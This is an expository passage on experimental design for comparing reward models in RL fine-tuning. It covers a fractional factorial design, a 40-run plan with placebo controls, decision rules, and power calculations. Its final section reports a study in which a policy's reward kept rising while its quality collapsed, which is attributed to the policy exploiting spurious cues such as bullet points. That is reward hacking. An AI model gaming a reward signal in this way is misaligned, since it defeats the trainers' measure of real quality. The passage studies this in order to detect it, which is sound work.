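A factorial design varies several things at once. Wang and colleagues wanted to measure the effects of four features of a reward model, each at a high or low value. Testing every combination would have required 16 edited models, but they used a fractional factorial design with eight. They coded high as +1 and low as −1, and set the fourth feature to the product of the other three. Each feature was then high in four models and low in four, so all eight contributed to every estimate. Changing one feature at a time would have taken 20 models to reach the same precision, with four unedited and four for each feature.

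This saving makes some combined effects indistinguishable. In this design, an extra effect from raising the value of headers and lists together looks the same as one from raising summaries and link lists together. Failed runs also do more harm in this design. The two edits that Wang and colleagues excluded for runaway length both lowered the value of headers and raised that of summaries. Among the six remaining edits, every one that raised the value of summaries also raised that of headers, which makes the two effects harder to separate.

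An evaluator could use the same design to vary the reward model, algorithm, β and starting policy in eight combinations instead of 16. With only three of these factors, halving the design is a bad idea because the difference between the reward models could not be separated from any joint effect of the other two factors.

### A plan for 40 runs

Suppose a team has adapted a reward model to a new domain using a few hundred expert labels, and wants to know whether it trains a better policy than the unadapted one. It can afford 40 runs and hasn't settled on an algorithm or a value of β. After putting the two reward models' scores on a common scale, it could divide the runs like this:

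| Reward | RLOO, β = 0.05 | RLOO, β = 0.01 | GRPO, β = 0.05 | GRPO, β = 0.01 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted reward model | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unadapted reward model | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Placebo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Random scores | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The placebo is the unadapted reward model retrained on the experts' response pairs, with its own scores as labels. If each run takes 400 steps and uses as much compute as Wang and colleagues' 400-step runs, the whole plan takes 1,024 GPU-hours, or a little over five days on eight GPUs.

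The true reward is each final policy's win rate against the untrained policy's answers on new prompts from the domain, so the untrained policy scores 50% by definition. A language model can judge all 40 policies if experts check a sample of its verdicts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an in-house arena that predicted a 56.5% win rate over another model, close to the 56.3% from human raters. That was a single comparison, so the team still needs its own check, with labels it didn't use for the adaptation.

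Win rates can vary a lot between runs. For ordinary Dr.GRPO, Ono and colleagues report standard deviations of 2.3 to 6.5 points over three seeds, depending on the task and policy. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two averages of 16 runs has a standard error of

4 × √(2/16) ≈ 1.4 points

and a 95% interval of about 2.9 points either way. Using all 40 runs for the two reward models would narrow this only to 2.6 points, so the controls cost little precision. Nor does using two algorithms and two values of β widen the interval, as long as results vary equally between runs in all four combinations.

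Before training, the team decides that a gain of less than 3 points isn't worth the trouble of maintaining a second reward model, and it sets a rule for judging the result. The adapted model wins if the whole interval for the difference is above 0. Otherwise, it loses if the whole interval is below 3. If neither condition holds, the result is inconclusive and the team keeps the unadapted model for now.

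| Adapted | Unadapted | Difference | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61.0 | 56.0 | +5.0 | 2.1 to 7.9 | Win |
| 55.2 | 56.0 | −0.8 | −3.7 to 2.1 | Loss |
| 57.8 | 56.0 | +1.8 | −1.1 to 4.7 | No answer |

If the adapted model is really 4 points better, this plan gives a win about 78% of the time and no answer in nearly all other cases. If the two are equally good, it gives a loss 52% of the time and no answer 46% of the time. Forty runs may therefore not settle the question. If the standard deviation were 2 points instead of 4, almost every result would be a win or a loss.

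An average over four combinations can hide a reversal in one of them, so the rule needs an exception. The interval within one combination is about ±5.8 points. If the adapted model is worse by more than that in any combination, the team reports the four results separately instead of declaring an overall win. This catches only large reversals. A team that already knows which algorithm and β it will use should do all 32 main runs with them.

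The team can run one seed of everything first, which takes 16 runs, to find crashes and faulty settings. It shouldn't use those results to decide whether to stop, because stopping whenever the difference looks good produces more false wins than the 95% interval implies. Adding seeds after an unclear result also produces extra false wins, unless the plan already included a second batch and a stricter threshold.

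All this concerns one adapted reward model. To test the adaptation method, the team could train four adapted models, each with a different seed and sample of labels, and use each for one of the four runs in every combination. This requires no more policy runs, but the team would then have to analyze the four reward models, not the 16 policies, as the independent repeats.

### When accuracy rises but the policy does not improve

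Suppose the adaptation raised accuracy on held-out expert labels from 62% to 70%, but the difference between the policies was −0.8 points, the second result in the table. Under the rule, this is a loss regardless of the accuracy.

Lai and colleagues found a more extreme case. They compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, on three benchmarks. RRM-32B was 0.6 points more accurate on two and 0.1 points less accurate on the third. They then trained a Qwen3-8B policy on each reward model with the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the quality of the policy trained on RRM-32B collapsed while the other policy kept improving.

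They suspected that RRM-32B often gave the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring a comforting answer because it used bullet points. Depending on the benchmark, between 37% and 62% of its correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. A policy could learn to exploit such cues. Two reward models are too few to establish that this caused the collapse, and the mismatch rates depend on a single language model, Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches.

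Training on labels can make this problem worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B only to give correct verdicts, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that had unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. A reward model adapted on a few hundred labels could learn similar shortcuts.

The team's controls help narrow down the cause. If the adapted model's score kept rising while the true reward peaked and fell, the policy has probably learned to produce responses that the labels didn't cover, and the next labels should come from the trained policies' output. If the score barely rose under RLOO but the policies did better under GRPO, the adaptation may have shrunk the differences between scores on some prompts. If the adapted, unadapted and placebo policies all ended at the same level, well above the policies trained on random scores,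 the policy or the test may be limiting the results.

The held-out accuracy of 70% may also not apply to the trained policies' responses, particularly if other models wrote the held-out responses. Experts could label 200 pairs of the policies' responses, which would measure accuracy to within about 7 points, enough to distinguish 70% from 55%.
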